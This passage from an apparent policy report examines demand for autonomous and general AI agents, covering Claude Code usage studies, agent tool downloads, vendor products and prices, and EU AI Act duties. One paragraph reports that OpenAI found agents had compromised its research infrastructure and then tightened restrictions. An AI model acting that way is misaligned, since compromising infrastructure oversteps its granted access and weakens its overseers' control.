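A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In an average session, the user made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Users therefore gave Claude a lot of autonomy in carrying out tasks they had chosen.

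People who knew more about the task delegated more of it. An expert's instruction typically led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Much of this gap comes from differences in the kind of work, its value and the model used. After adjusting for these and other factors, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up its five-point expertise scale, or about 41% more for an expert than for a novice. The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, so it misses the most autonomous use.

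In the roughly 70% of sessions where Anthropic could infer the user's occupation, computing jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance, but management, sales and legal jobs were among the fastest growing. The work also became more varied. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while data analysis and writing documents together rose from about 10% to 20%. People were using a product sold for coding to do other work, which is evidence of demand for generality as well as autonomy.

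### Tools that read, reason and act

Stein's study of 177,436 agent tools covers agents from many developers. The tools come from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein had a language model sort the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools analyse information or plan, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

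Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools, and servers for this work received 90% of downloads. Stein also compares the share of computing and mathematical occupations across several studies.

| What the study measured | Share in computing and mathematical occupations |
| --- | --- |
| Jobs worldwide | 1.8% |
| Use of ChatGPT | 36.6% |
| Use of Anthropic's chatbot | 36.0% |
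| Use of Claude through other companies' products | 51.7% |
| Use of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | 30.4% |
| Downloads of public agent tools | 92.0% |

The studies count different things, so small differences between them mean little. But Comet is an agent, and its coding share is no higher than the chatbots'. Agent use may therefore be concentrated in coding as much because of who installs agent tools as because of which jobs suit agents.

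The rise in action tools from 27% to 65% of downloads came mainly from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools like these grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved tools that act. A developer who installs a browser tool so that an agent can read any website also lets it click on anything, so the download does not show whether the developer wanted breadth or the ability to act.

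Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has 20 action tools and five perception tools, each download adds 20 uses to the action total and five to the perception total, even if the user installed it only to read a single file.

### Why coding suits unsupervised agents

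Several features of coding make it easier to let an agent work unsupervised. Programmers can easily test code by running it, and they can usually return to an earlier version if a change goes wrong. Many users are experts who can recognise a bad result. Because the work is digital, an agent can do nearly all of it through text commands, in a copy of the real system.

The cost-of-checking example from the first section shows how much this matters. In that example, a person's check cost $5 and caught 80% of errors, and an uncaught error cost $500. Suppose an agent gets 5% of tasks wrong. Suppose the team then adds automatic tests that cost almost nothing and catch 90% of the agent's errors, which the agent fixes. Finally, suppose the team can undo a bad change so quickly that an error costs only $50.

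| Situation | Expected cost per task, agent alone | Expected cost per task, with a person's check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tests, errors cost $500 | $25.00 | $10.00 |
| Tests, errors cost $500 | $2.50 | $5.50 |
| Tests, errors cost $50 | $0.25 | $5.05 |

When tests check the agent's work, dropping the human check saves money, even though the model makes as many mistakes as before. If mistakes can also be reversed quickly, leaving the agent alone costs a hundredth of what it did at first. A software company may therefore give its agents more autonomy than a hospital does simply because autonomy costs it less.

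Expertise has two opposing effects. An expert can check faster and catch more errors, which in the formula is a reason to keep checking. But an expert can also see at a glance when a running job is going wrong, which makes it easier to stop approving every step.

Tests catch only the kinds of errors someone thought to test for, so a security flaw can pass them all and cost far more than $500. The investor Tunguz cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 66% of developers complained of AI code that was "almost right, but not quite" and 45% said debugging it took longer than writing the code themselves.

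### Which other occupations share these features

Few occupations share all of them, though many include some tasks that do. The table is a rough judgment, not a measurement.

| Task | Is there a cheap test? | Can one undo a mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proofs written for a proof-checking program | Yes | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | In part. Accounts must balance, but an expense can still be in the wrong category | Usually, before the company files its accounts |
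| Data analysis | In part. The program runs, but the method may be wrong | Yes, until someone acts on the result |
| Drafting a contract | No. A flaw may appear only in a dispute | Yes, until the parties sign |
| Laboratory experiments | No. The test is another experiment | Not the time and materials |
| Treating a patient | No | Often not |

Anthropic says it is an open question whether other fields will adopt agents as software has. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, it notes, which could slow the growth of trust. In science, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* identifies validation as the new bottleneck. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the lab.

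People in other occupations can get some of coding's advantages by turning a task into a program. In one of Anthropic's examples, a lawyer builds a script that flags missing clauses across a folder of contracts. The lawyer can test the script on contracts with known gaps, whereas if an agent reviewed the contracts itself, each of its judgments would need a separate check. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs had verified success 29% of the time, close to the 34% for people in software.

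Developers have sometimes automated work before it was safe to do so. Stein found that the number of public servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, although some of these payments, such as cryptocurrency transfers, are hard to reverse. But this figure counts only what developers published, and many of the servers may have few users.

### AI companies as customers of their own agents

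AI companies are among the heaviest users of coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices outside customers pay. The top tenth each used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures running time, often with several agents working at once, and does not mean that one agent did three days of research in a day.

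These researchers still steered much of the work. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. But according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the top 1% of users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026, which is too much for anyone to watch closely or approve step by step.

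Agents have also spread beyond OpenAI's researchers. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI research shows agents handling 8 hour tasks as Codex adoption soars* reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI employees generated with AI each week, including most of the text in the legal and recruiting departments. This share overstates how far agents have spread, because an agent that works for an hour generates far more text than a chatbot that answers a question.

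AI writes 75% of new code at Google, and developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. That share doesn't measure how much autonomy the AI has. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that people remained involved in AI research and that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so AI completed only about one in eight without that kind of help.

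Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible if agents help with many parts of the work but people still set the overall pace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect how much of their research companies have automated.

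This use is hard to classify as demand or supply because the buyer and the seller are the same company. Suppose an OpenAI researcher wants an agent that can run experiments overnight, colleagues build it, and the company starts selling it a month later. The researcher's request was demand, but for an outside customer who never asked for such an agent, its release is supply push. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so this sequence is probably common.

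The usual signs of demand are also weaker evidence inside a supplier. The $600 a day is a list price, but OpenAI pays only its computing costs. Managers may also have strategic reasons for wanting their staff to use agents. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the kind of automation Drexler expected from separate services. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025.

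Some Google DeepMind employees are allowed to use Claude Code. Google is an investor in Anthropic but has more reason to promote its own models, so these employees' choice of a competitor's product is somewhat better evidence of demand. However, they are choosing between general coding agents, so their choice doesn't show whether they would prefer narrower tools.

### The four tests for coding agents

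Users asked for some of these abilities before the big developers supplied them. An unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar came out in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own. But Anthropic had released the protocol that made the tool possible the month before, so a supplier's decision still came first.

Claude Code comes unusually close to offering different levels of autonomy at the same price, since users can approve each action or auto-approve all of them. Even the most experienced users kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions. As for breadth, general-purpose tools made up 14% of the public tools in Stein's study but 45% of downloads, partly because one browser tool can do the job of many narrow ones.

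It is less clear how long people would keep using agents without encouragement. Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it, which is hard to explain as curiosity, but Anthropic's two studies do not report how many people stop using it. Most of the detailed records belong to companies that sell agents and choose what to publish. Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action. Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute, has no agents to sell but can see only public tools.

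Anthropic's staff provide the most direct evidence on whether users relax their limits as agents improve. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This pattern fits the fourth test for a buyer who wants autonomy, although people may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

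OpenAI, by contrast, tightened restrictions on its AI systems in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. In August, early evidence suggested that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments. It restricted a more capable model more tightly because that model's mistakes could do more damage.

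## What AI vendors choose to sell, and why

Buyers can only choose from what vendors offer. Some vendors sell general agents, some sell agents for particular business tasks, and some sell cheaper models for jobs that don't need the best one. OpenAI sells all three, using closely related models, so comparing its products helps show which differences between them come from what customers want.

### Current products and prices

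OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts their users connect. OpenAI made Dots available on its $20 plan on December 2, 2026 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, can do similar work, and Meta plans to charge sellers a fee when Muse helps complete a sale (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

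Business software companies such as Salesforce and HubSpot mostly sell agents for specific tasks, such as answering customers' questions. OpenAI's cheaper models include GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic's include Haiku.

| Strategy | Product | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General agent | Dots | Included in ChatGPT plans from $20 a month ($100 until December) |
| General agent | Muse | Free, with a charge for heavier use or more advanced models |
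| Task-specific agent | Salesforce's Agentforce | $2 per conversation at its launch in 2024 |
| Cheaper model | GPT-6.2 Sol | About one-seventh the cost of GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, by OpenAI's own test |

These prices affect what buyers appear to want. Someone who already pays $20 a month for ChatGPT can give a Dot a tenth kind of task at no extra charge, so using it for many kinds of task doesn't show that they would pay for that range. A company that pays $2 per conversation can compare that price with the cost of an employee, and has to decide separately whether each further task is worth automating.

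### How much autonomy the products allow

The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues covers 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, five work mainly in a browser or on a phone or computer screen, and 13 are platforms on which companies build agents. Staufer and colleagues rated all 30 on the five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, based on companies' public documents rather than tests.

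| Type of agent | Usual level | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat assistant | 1 to 3 | Gives an instruction, reads the result and gives the next one |
| Browser agent | 4 to 5 | Gives a task, with little chance to intervene before it ends |
| Company platform, while someone builds the agent | 1 to 2 | Chooses the steps, triggers and limits, sometimes with AI help |
| Company platform, once the agent is running | Often 3 to 5 | May do nothing, because an event such as a new email starts the agent |

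The levels in the last two rows describe different activities, setting up an agent and running it, so the difference between them doesn't mean that companies plan cautious agents and then run reckless ones. On HubSpot's platform, for example, an employee fills in a template for an agent and chooses what triggers it. The agent needs approval for its actions by default, but the employee can remove that requirement. The agent can then operate at level 5, responding to a change in a customer's record without anyone watching.

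A person still controls such an agent, but mostly in advance. The agent may have a lot of autonomy but do only one job, using only the company's own databases. Such an agent is bounded rather than general, so high ratings for deployed business agents are not evidence that companies want general agents.

The ratings also describe the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. Many customers probably set up something more limited, as most of the builders in the study by Pan and colleagues did.

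Of the 30 general agents in the Index, vendors promote 12 for research and summarising, 11 for automating business processes, and seven for tasks such as filling in forms and making bookings. Even companies selling general agents apparently expect customers to look for help with something specific. The Index cannot show how the market divides between general and narrow agents, because it leaves out agents for a single field, such as law.

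Vendors also choose when an agent asks for permission by default. Four of the browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, whereas coding agents that run in a terminal ask before they edit files or run commands. Some of the autonomy that users seem to prefer may simply be the default setting.

### Why AI labs prefer general models

A lab pays to train a model once, however many uses customers find for it. Suppose training costs $2 billion and the model is good at 200 kinds of job. Specialised models would be cheaper only if the lab could train one for each job at an average cost below $10 million. If customers wanted help with only 20 kinds of job, that threshold would rise to $100 million, making specialised models much more attractive.

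Forlini's *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show $895.4 billion in signed purchase agreements, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the agreements equal more than 13 years of revenue.

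Much of this computing will run models for customers, though, and that cost rises with every task. Only the training cost per use falls as customers find more uses. The commitments are therefore better evidence that Anthropic needs enormous sales than that it needs a general model. But such sales would be hard to reach in one industry. The largest use of Anthropic's models is software engineering, followed by financial documents, legal research, customer support and government work, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

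Labs also hope that what a model learns from one kind of work will help with others. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes GPT-6 Astra as state of the art in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. One model can evidently be good at all of these, but this is weaker evidence that skills transfer, since OpenAI could have trained it on each separately. The coding company Poolside bet on specialization instead and trained coding models from scratch, partly on code that it generated and ran itself. Code suits this kind of training because it is easy to test.

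### Aims, investors and wages

The labs set their aims before they had customers. OpenAI began in 2015 with the goal of building AGI safely, five years before it let outside developers use GPT-3. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's public benefit purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit. That wording does not commit Anthropic to general agents, because advanced AI could in principle consist of many narrow services.

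Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to help build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company with that plan has a reason to build agents that can do research even if every customer wants a chatbot. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's products, said the company wants to build a personal agent that can help with "everything in your life" (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*).

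Investors give labs another reason to aim for breadth, because a company whose AI can do many kinds of work can claim a larger market than one that sells only legal software. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the revenue it would earn if it captured its whole market, was worth more than $30 trillion a year. That is close to the annual output of the US economy. Anthropic reportedly based the figure on all the work that AI models could do, rather than on what companies spend on software.

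The reasoning behind the figure explains why vendors want to sell autonomous agents, although the figure is not a sales forecast and one technology analyst called it absurd. Suppose a company pays 20 customer service staff $50,000 a year each and spends $40,000 a year on their software. A vendor with a better program for those staff is competing for the $40,000. If the vendor instead sells an agent that handles half of the inquiries alone, the agent could save up to $500,000 a year in wages, and the vendor can ask for a share of that. If staff have to check every answer the agent gives, and checking takes half as long as answering, the saving falls to $250,000.

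So a vendor that wants money from wage budgets has a strong reason to reduce the supervision its agents need. It has less reason to make each agent general, because an agent that only answers customers can replace customer service workers. Generality matters to a vendor that wants a share of wages in every occupation, which is what the $30 trillion figure implies.

Investors can also push the other way, toward lower costs. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more in cash than it takes in this year, and its computing bills have reportedly deterred some potential investors. A lab in this position has good reason to use cheaper models wherever it can.

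### The case for simpler products

The labs' advice to developers is more modest than their advertising. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (2024) recommends the simplest solution that works, which may mean not building an agent at all. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) notes that ordinary software with fixed rules may be enough. It also suggests starting with the most capable model, then testing whether smaller ones still give acceptable results.

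The labs' advice to use simpler systems is fairly credible because these systems use less computing and so earn the labs less per task. But a customer whose project fails may stop paying, so the labs don't lose much by giving this advice. The advice is also about engineering, and a customer may want a general agent even when something simpler would work.

OpenAI takes the same approach with Presence, its product for building business agents. According to OpenAI, each deployment starts with a specific job, such as resolving billing problems or supporting insurance claims. The agent gets only the information and system access it needs for that job, and the customer decides when it must ask for approval or hand the work to a person.

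OpenAI introduced Presence, a bounded agent for companies, and Dots, a general agent for consumers, at about the same time, and it has the same models available for both. If only its own costs and aims determined the form of its products, it would have less reason to sell the two groups different kinds of agent. The difference probably reflects the customers. A company has a large volume of one kind of work and is accountable for mistakes, while a person at home has many small tasks of different kinds. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also turns Dots on by default in its ChatGPT plan for large companies.

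Specialist vendors claim that general models are not reliable enough for professional work. Eleanor Lightbody, who runs the legal software company Luminance, said in 2025 that lawyers need a system that is "accurate every single time" or admits when it doesn't know (TechTarget's *Why enterprise AI is moving toward customization*). Luminance tests several models on each task, including general ones from other companies, and rejects any that scores 95% or less. Lightbody has a commercial interest in this claim, and general models have improved a great deal since then. But specialist vendors can also use the improved models and choose among them for each task.

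### When a cheaper model pays

Whether a cheaper model saves money depends on how often the customer does the same job. Suppose a large model costs seven cents per task and a small one costs one cent, but the customer has to spend $50,000 adapting and testing the small one. The small model saves six cents per task, so it pays for itself after about 833,000 tasks.

| Tasks a year | Large model | Small model, including adaptation |
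| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | $7,000 | $51,000 |
| 5 million | $350,000 | $100,000 |

An insurer with five million similar letters would therefore adapt the small model, while a company with 50 different jobs of 2,000 tasks each would use the large one for everything. Both want the cheapest way to get their work done, whether the AI is narrow or general.

Customers seem to care about cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that every large company was now thinking about what it spends on AI and what it gets in return. An investor quoted by Nolan expects cheap single-industry models built on open-source systems to take business from Anthropic.

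The labs now use cheaper models inside their own general agents. OpenAI launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra, its largest model, and in November began routing some tasks to the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra. The user still deals with a single assistant and may not know which model did the work. This resembles the single interface Drexler describes, but Terra is also a general model, so OpenAI is dividing the work mainly by difficulty and cost rather than by subject.

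### OpenAI's first consumer agents

Consumers are a useful test of demand because no manager tells them to use an agent. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, could click, scroll and type on websites. At a demonstration in 2025, it bought basketball tickets and ordered groceries, but it was slow and kept asking for confirmation. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained it to ask whenever an action might affect the real world. OpenAI was limiting the agent's autonomy, and at least one reporter in the audience found the questions obtrusive.

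In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could build a financial model or buy the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* reports that the number of paying users who tried it each week fell from about four million around the launch to below one million within a few months. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

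OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. The agent's four million users were about 11% of the 35 million people who paid for ChatGPT, but only 0.6% of all 680 million users. If the goal referred to all users, it meant 68 million people, nearly twice the number who paid, so OpenAI may have planned to offer the agent for free later.

A person who knew the project told The Information that people did not know what to do with ChatGPT Agent, a general agent that used a browser. This is evidence against the idea that consumers were waiting for a general agent. The product also had problems with speed, reliability and security, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, so some people may have wanted a general agent without those problems.

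OpenAI first responded by turning to specialised agents such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. But in July 2026 it launched ChatGPT Work, which carries out long tasks across a person's apps and files, and announced that it would close Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent (Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*). Dots followed in September. If OpenAI had only followed its customers, it might have stayed with specialised agents after such a weak year. It evidently acted on its own belief that general agents would sell once they worked better.

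### Sign-ups and delegated actions

Demand looks much stronger in 2026, though companies count their users in very different ways.

| Product | Reported number | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Agent, at its 2025 peak | 4 million | Paying weekly users |
| ChatGPT Agent, a few months later | Under 1 million | Paying weekly users |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | 10 million | Weekly users of both products combined |
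| Muse, October 2026 | Over 10 million | People in the US and Canada who had set it up |
| Muse, weeks after launch | Over 3 million | People who gave it at least one prompt a week |
| Grok Bot, November 2026 | 800,000 | Paid weekly users |

The combined figure for Codex and ChatGPT Work comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Codex was already popular with programmers, so the figure is weak evidence of demand for ChatGPT Work, the newer product. The figure for Grok Bot, a personal assistant from SpaceX, comes from Osmonbekov's *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026). Forlini's report on the wider release of Dots doesn't give a number of users, and the $100 price would have kept that number low until December.

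Muse reached 10 million accounts in about six weeks (CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026)), but opening an account for a free product takes little commitment. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that more than four million people used Muse in some way each week, including the three million who prompted it. The other million or so may only have read something it sent them.

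Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said a quarter of the people who set up Muse use it every day. That would be about 2.5 million people, which is surprisingly high if only three million prompt it in a week. The internal data may be older, or Zuckerberg may have counted people who open the app without asking for anything.

None of these numbers measures how often people delegate tasks to an agent. A person who asks Muse which vacuum cleaner to buy counts as a user, but is using it as a chatbot. To show demand for an agent, a company would have to report how many tasks people gave it to carry out, how many it finished, and whether those people later gave it another task.

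Purchases are the best evidence that people delegate. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, and the average purchase is over $200. Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits in the first week because people bought more than expected. But accounts of what Zuckerberg said differ. According to a Ukrainian report, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), the $200 average applied to about a quarter of the engaged users who had bought something. Neither account gives the number of purchases.

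That number will matter to Meta, which earns several hundred dollars a year from each American who uses its apps and expects Muse to earn more. If Meta took 5% of each $200 purchase, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would need 30 such purchases a year to earn $300 from one user. People would have to let Muse handle a fair part of their ordinary shopping.

### What people used ChatGPT for before

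In 2025, OpenAI published a study of how people used ChatGPT, which then had 700 million weekly users. According to a summary in the news digest *Qwen pilots new attention mechanisms*, practical guidance, information and help with writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and about 70% of use was unrelated to work. In all three main uses, ChatGPT produces text and the person decides what to do with it, so most people were using a general tool in Karnofsky's sense.

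The pattern is similar in newer OpenAI data. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of consumer requests. Writing has fallen from 34% to 21% since July 2024, and coding help is down to 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Some of the coding may have moved to agents such as Codex.

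This baseline shows that hundreds of millions of people wanted AI for many kinds of tasks and used AI that had little autonomy. It doesn't show that they would have refused more autonomy, since for most of that time ChatGPT could do little except answer. It also counts messages, which understates how much people delegate. Someone might send 20 messages to plan a trip with a chatbot, but only one to have an agent book it.

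### Whether consumers or vendors led

The order of events suggests that AI vendors had decided to build personal agents before Muse succeeded, although Forlini writes that Muse's success convinced the industry that such agents were the next step. SpaceX introduced Grok Bot in August 2026, before Muse came out on September 8. OpenAI unveiled Dots three weeks after Muse, too soon to have built them in response. OpenAI was also offering a general agent before it knew what customers wanted from it. Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the company began with a small group partly to learn how people would use the product.

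The new agents also help when people don't know what to ask for. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that suggests ideas, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that Dots will "find ways to help before you ask". A Dot might notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. If the user is pleased, the agent has met a real need, but the idea for the task came from the vendor's product. This makes it harder to say whether demand came first.

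Current prices are a poor guide to what people would pay. Elon Musk said that Grok Bot's running costs were "unsustainably high relative to revenue", even with 800,000 paying users. Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own cloud computer, and the company could offer them on the $20 plan only after making its models more efficient. Meta hopes to cut the cost of running Muse by more than 90%. Consumers have not had to choose between a general agent and several narrow ones at prices that cover the costs.

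It is also too early to know whether people will keep using these agents. Muse had been out for six weeks when Zuckerberg gave its numbers, and ChatGPT Agent also looked popular at first. Figures for next spring would be much better evidence, because the novelty will have worn off and Meta may have started charging sellers.

So far, the vendors have kept people in charge of spending money. US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*), and a Dot that finds a refund requests it only after the user agrees. This is close to level 4 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, where the user approves important steps. OpenAI could learn whether customers want to give Dots more autonomy by letting them set an amount below which a Dot may buy without asking, and counting how many raise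 it as the agent makes fewer mistakes.

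## Where rules could act on buyers, deployers or developers

A rule about AI can apply to the developer that trains a model, the deployer that runs a system, or the buyer that pays for it. One company can have several of these roles, as when an insurer buys an agent and runs it on its own claims. Whoever writes the rule needs to know who wants the product, because that affects how much the rule costs and how hard people will try to get around it.

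### What buyers lose and how they respond

Suppose a rule removes a product, and the best legal alternative is worth G dollars a year less to the buyer. Getting around the rule costs C, and the buyer has a chance q of paying a fine F. A buyer who cares only about money will break the rule if G > C + qF.

Suppose a law bans general agents, and a company replaces one with several bounded agents that do the same work for $5,000 more a year. It could defy the law by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but that would cost an extra $20,000 a year, so it will obey even if nobody enforces the law. Suppose the law instead makes vendors build in human approval of every action, and the approvals cost the company $60,000 a year in wages. Running the downloadable model without approvals would then save it $40,000 a year. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, only a fine above $400,000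 would deter it.

The company accepts the first law because it never cared much about generality, as one would expect if general agents come mainly from supply push. Buyers lose little from a limit on generality if developers build general models for their own aims, but a limit raises prices if developers build them because one general model is cheaper to make than many specialised ones. In the previous section's example, a $2 billion model could do 200 kinds of job. If specialised models cost $30 million each, replacing it would cost $6 billion, and customers would probably pay part of the difference.

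| Main source of pressure | Likely effect of limiting every frontier developer | Where rules have most leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' aims | Buyers lose little, but developers resist | Developers |
| Developers' costs | Buyers pay more | Developers, if the benefit justifies the higher price |
| Buyers want generality | Buyers look for other general models | Developers and those who distribute models |
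| Buyers want autonomy | Buyers add autonomy to whatever model they can get | Conditions on use, liability and purchasing |

A buyer can escape a limit much more easily when it applies to only one developer. The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because rival companies sold similar models without Anthropic's bans. If every frontier developer had kept the same bans, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting the bans and using a weaker model.

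The evidence so far mostly describes a mixed case, in which a general model serves many bounded uses. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 uses are dangerous. Weakening the model affects all 1,000, while a rule about uses can target just the 20, but authorities then have to find them, possibly across thousands of companies. Supervising developers is simpler, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied run on three model families. It therefore makes sense to make developers responsible for dangers in the model itself, such as an ability to help with hacking, and deployers responsible for dangers that depend on the job the model is given.

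### The EU's separate duties for models and uses

The EU's AI Act makes roughly this division. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which already applied, according to the law firm Steptoe.

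| What the Act regulates | What triggers the duties | When they apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose models | Ability to do a wide range of tasks | Since August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk, which have extra duties | More than 10²⁵ computing operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | Since August 2025 |
| Systems for listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | Intended purpose | December 2, 2027 |
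| Systems that are safety components of regulated products, or are such products themselves | Intended purpose, if the product needs an outside safety assessment | August 2, 2028 |

The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, the model and the system, and that different companies may be responsible for each. The duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it is used in, the actions it takes and the people it affects. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that writes and tests code usually isn't, even if it works alone for much longer.

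According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. An employer therefore cannot avoid the duties by having a manager sign every rejection. For models, however, the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk.

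In the EU, who enforces the rules also depends on whether a company built its system on its own model. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, systems that a company builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other deployers. If OpenAI sells an agent that runs on GPT, it will usually deal with the AI Office, whereas a bank that builds its own agent on GPT will deal with its national authority.

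### Who is responsible when a general product gets a risky job

An employer might buy a general assistant and use it to rank job applicants. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes the view that the user of such a system may have to take on the provider's duties because the user determines its specific use. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original vendor must then hand over documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. The vendor can avoid these duties by clearly telling customers not to turn the product into a high-risk system.

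The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for the vendor to leave everything to the employer. If the vendor presents its product as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the product counts as high-risk from the start. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. The guidelines are not binding, but a vendor that says its agent can help with everything would have trouble meeting this standard.

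The draft raises the cost of selling general products but does not restrict general models. A vendor could respond by selling bounded products, which would suit buyers who want only certain tasks done. It could also keep the general product, write the exclusion into every manual and advertisement, and leave the risk to customers who break the rule. This second response is cheap for the vendor, and the rule would then work only if national authorities found those customers.

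A company that modifies a model could also escape the duties for model developers. Under Commission guidance from July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change is large enough, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a company could use almost 2 × 10²⁵ on its own changes without crossing it. Giving the model tools and permission to act alone takes practically no training, so a company can turn a tool into an agent without becoming a model provider.

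Enzai, which sells AI compliance software, reads the draft guidelines as treating a group of agents working toward one high-risk decision as a single high-risk system. If that is right, splitting the work among many narrow agents, like the services in Drexler's model, would not exempt them.

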